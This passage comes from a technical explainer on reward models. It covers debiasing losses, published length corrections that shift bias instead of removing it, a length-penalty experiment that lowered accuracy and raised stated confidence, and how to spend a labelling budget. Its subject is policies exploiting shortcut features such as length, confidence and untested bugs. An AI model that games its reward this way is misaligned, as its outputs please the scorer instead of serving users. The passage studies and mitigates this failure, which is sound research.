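−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features, such as the same length and tone, and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The model must therefore produce a larger gap on pairs that it cannot separate by a shortcut. With λ₁ = 1, a perfectly matched pair with equal scores has a first term of 1.31 instead of 0.69. R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut across a batch of answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

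Ye and colleagues report that accuracy improved on unfamiliar preference data and that the trained policies used shortcuts less. However, the developer has to name the shortcuts in advance, and a shortcut may carry real information. Suppose the reward measures correctness perfectly, and correctness has the same variance as length and a correlation of 0.5 with it. Removing the correlation completely would mean subtracting half a point per unit of length, so the corrected reward would penalise a correct program for being long.

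None of these adjustments can recover a preference that is missing from the votes. For the inattentive raters in the earlier model, a perfect correction would lower the visible feature's weight from 1.45 to its informed value of 1, but would leave the hidden feature's weight at 0.5, below its informed value of 2. To raise that weight correctly, the developer has to know m, which can't be determined from votes alone. If m is zero, the hidden feature has no weight to multiply. Multiplying also enlarges errors, so quadrupling an estimate of 0.5 ± 0.2 gives 2.0 ± 0.8. Counterfactual retraining with hidden tests can do better because the tests add new information.

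### A length correction that passed its audit

A correction to the reward may also fail to remove the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers plotted against their lengths, then subtracts the curve from each reward. It reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

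That figure pools answers to different requests, but a policy only chooses between answers to the same request. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each request and selected the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N selection. They also measured the correlation between reward and length within each set of 64. In the table, a positive value means that longer answers tended to get higher rewards. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

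| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | Win rate after correction (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

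On AlpacaEval, the correlation grew in size for three of the four recent reward models, but all four now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, it grew for all four in the other direction. The last column compares the answers each reward model selected before and after the correction, allowing for length. The changes are small, but two losses and two gains are significant. The clearest harm was on GSM8K, where the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

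A length correction fitted across many requests can end up penalizing length within each one. Suppose requests that call for longer answers also tend to get higher rewards, so that average reward rises by 1.0 for each additional hundred words of average answer length. Within a single request, another hundred words adds only 0.2. If half the variation in length lies between requests and half within them, the pooled slope is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 per hundred words brings the pooled slope to zero but leaves a slope of −0.4 within each request, so the policy now earns more reward for shorter answers. Ye and colleagues' batch correlation could cause the same problem if a batch mixes many requests.

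In the other correction, Fein and colleagues compare long and short answers to the same request and remove the corresponding direction from the reward model's internal state. This moved the within-request correlation towards zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. The selected answers improved for four of them, but the Allen Institute model's win rate fell to 46.2%.

Even a correction that works when comparing responses to the same request can change other features. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork Llama 8B reward, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

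| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Correct answers to trivia questions | Average stated confidence | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became less accurate on trivia questions and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to training having shifted from rewarding length to rewarding confidence, since qualifications take up words. However, they did not measure whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the last trivia figure runs from 29% to 52%. The strongest penalty was also large for this reward model. Cutting 34 tokens reduced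 the penalty by 2.7 points, slightly more than the model had given for invented details in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can predict in general whether a correction will help, because the result depends on the policy trained afterward. In their simplest example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. Removing length from the reward changes the average quality of the trained policy's answers by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's answers and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With the same test answers and reward model, quality therefore falls by 0.5/β if ρ is 0.5 and rises by 0.5/β if ρ is −0.5.

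A developer therefore has to train or select with the corrected reward and measure what changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with true quality, for two different starting policies. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering quality.

### Spending a fixed budget

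Suppose a team has $40,000 and has measured an m of 0.25 for code correctness. An ordinary label costs $2, and writing tests for one request costs $20. These prices and the weights below are invented. The team could buy 20,000 more ordinary labels. It could write tests for 1,333 requests and collect five labels on each from raters who see the results, or about 6,700 labels in all. Or it could write tests for 2,000 requests and add the results directly to the reward.

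Under Xing's bound, one label at full attention carries about as much information as sixteen at an attention share of 0.25. The 6,700 informed labels therefore carry about as much information on bugs that the tests catch as 107,000 ordinary ones. This still overstates how informative the ordinary labels are, because it assumes that the team already knows m and can correct for it.

The effort example from the previous section shows how each correction affects the policy. The visible feature has an informed weight of 1, correctness that the tests can check has a weight of 1.8, and correctness that they cannot check has a weight of 0.9. The policy again divides one unit of effort, with the same diminishing returns, and the best possible true value is 2.25. The last column assumes that the reward model detects only a third of the difference between correct and buggy code, like the small coding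 model in the audit section.

| Purchase | Weights in the reward (visible, tested, untested) | True value | True value if the reward model detects a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1.45, 0.45, 0.225 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| Informed labels | 1.15, 1.80, 0.225 | 2.14 | 1.77 |
| Tests in the reward | 1.45, 2.61, 0.225 | 2.12 | 2.08 |

Collecting more ordinary labels only makes the estimates of the wrong weights more precise. Informed labels restore the weight of tested correctness. They also lower the weight on the visible feature, because raters no longer use it to guess at bugs that the tests reveal. For the direct reward, the team keeps the old preference reward and chooses c so that tested correctness is worth 1.8 times the visible feature. Tested correctness then needs a total weight of 1.8 × 1.45 = 2.61. The old reward already gives it 0.45, so c is 2.61 − 0.45 = 2.16.

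If the reward model can detect bugs, informed labels and direct tests do about equally well. If it can't, direct tests do much better because their results reach the policy without passing through the reward model. Before spending the money, the team should run the classifier test from the audit on its reward model and check m on its own kind of requests. If m were 0.9, ordinary labels would already give a true value of 2.24, and the team would have little reason to buy anything else.

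The decision may also depend on how many requests each option covers. InstructGPT used 31,000 requests in its final training step, so tests for 2,000 would cover about 6% of them. The policy might apply what it learned from those requests to the rest, but the team would have to verify this with new tests. Informed labels can affect the reward on every request if the reward model has learned to recognise bugs. The team can also combine the two by using the tests it writes for 1,333 requests both to inform raters and to score the policy's answers during training.

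Paying for informed labels or for tests in the reward doesn't help with bugs that the tests miss. With full information, the policy would put 16% of its effort into avoiding these bugs. It puts in about 2% with ordinary labels, 1% with informed labels and 0.6% with tests in the reward. The team should keep part of the budget for experts to examine a random sample of programs that pass every test, and turn the bugs they find into new tests.
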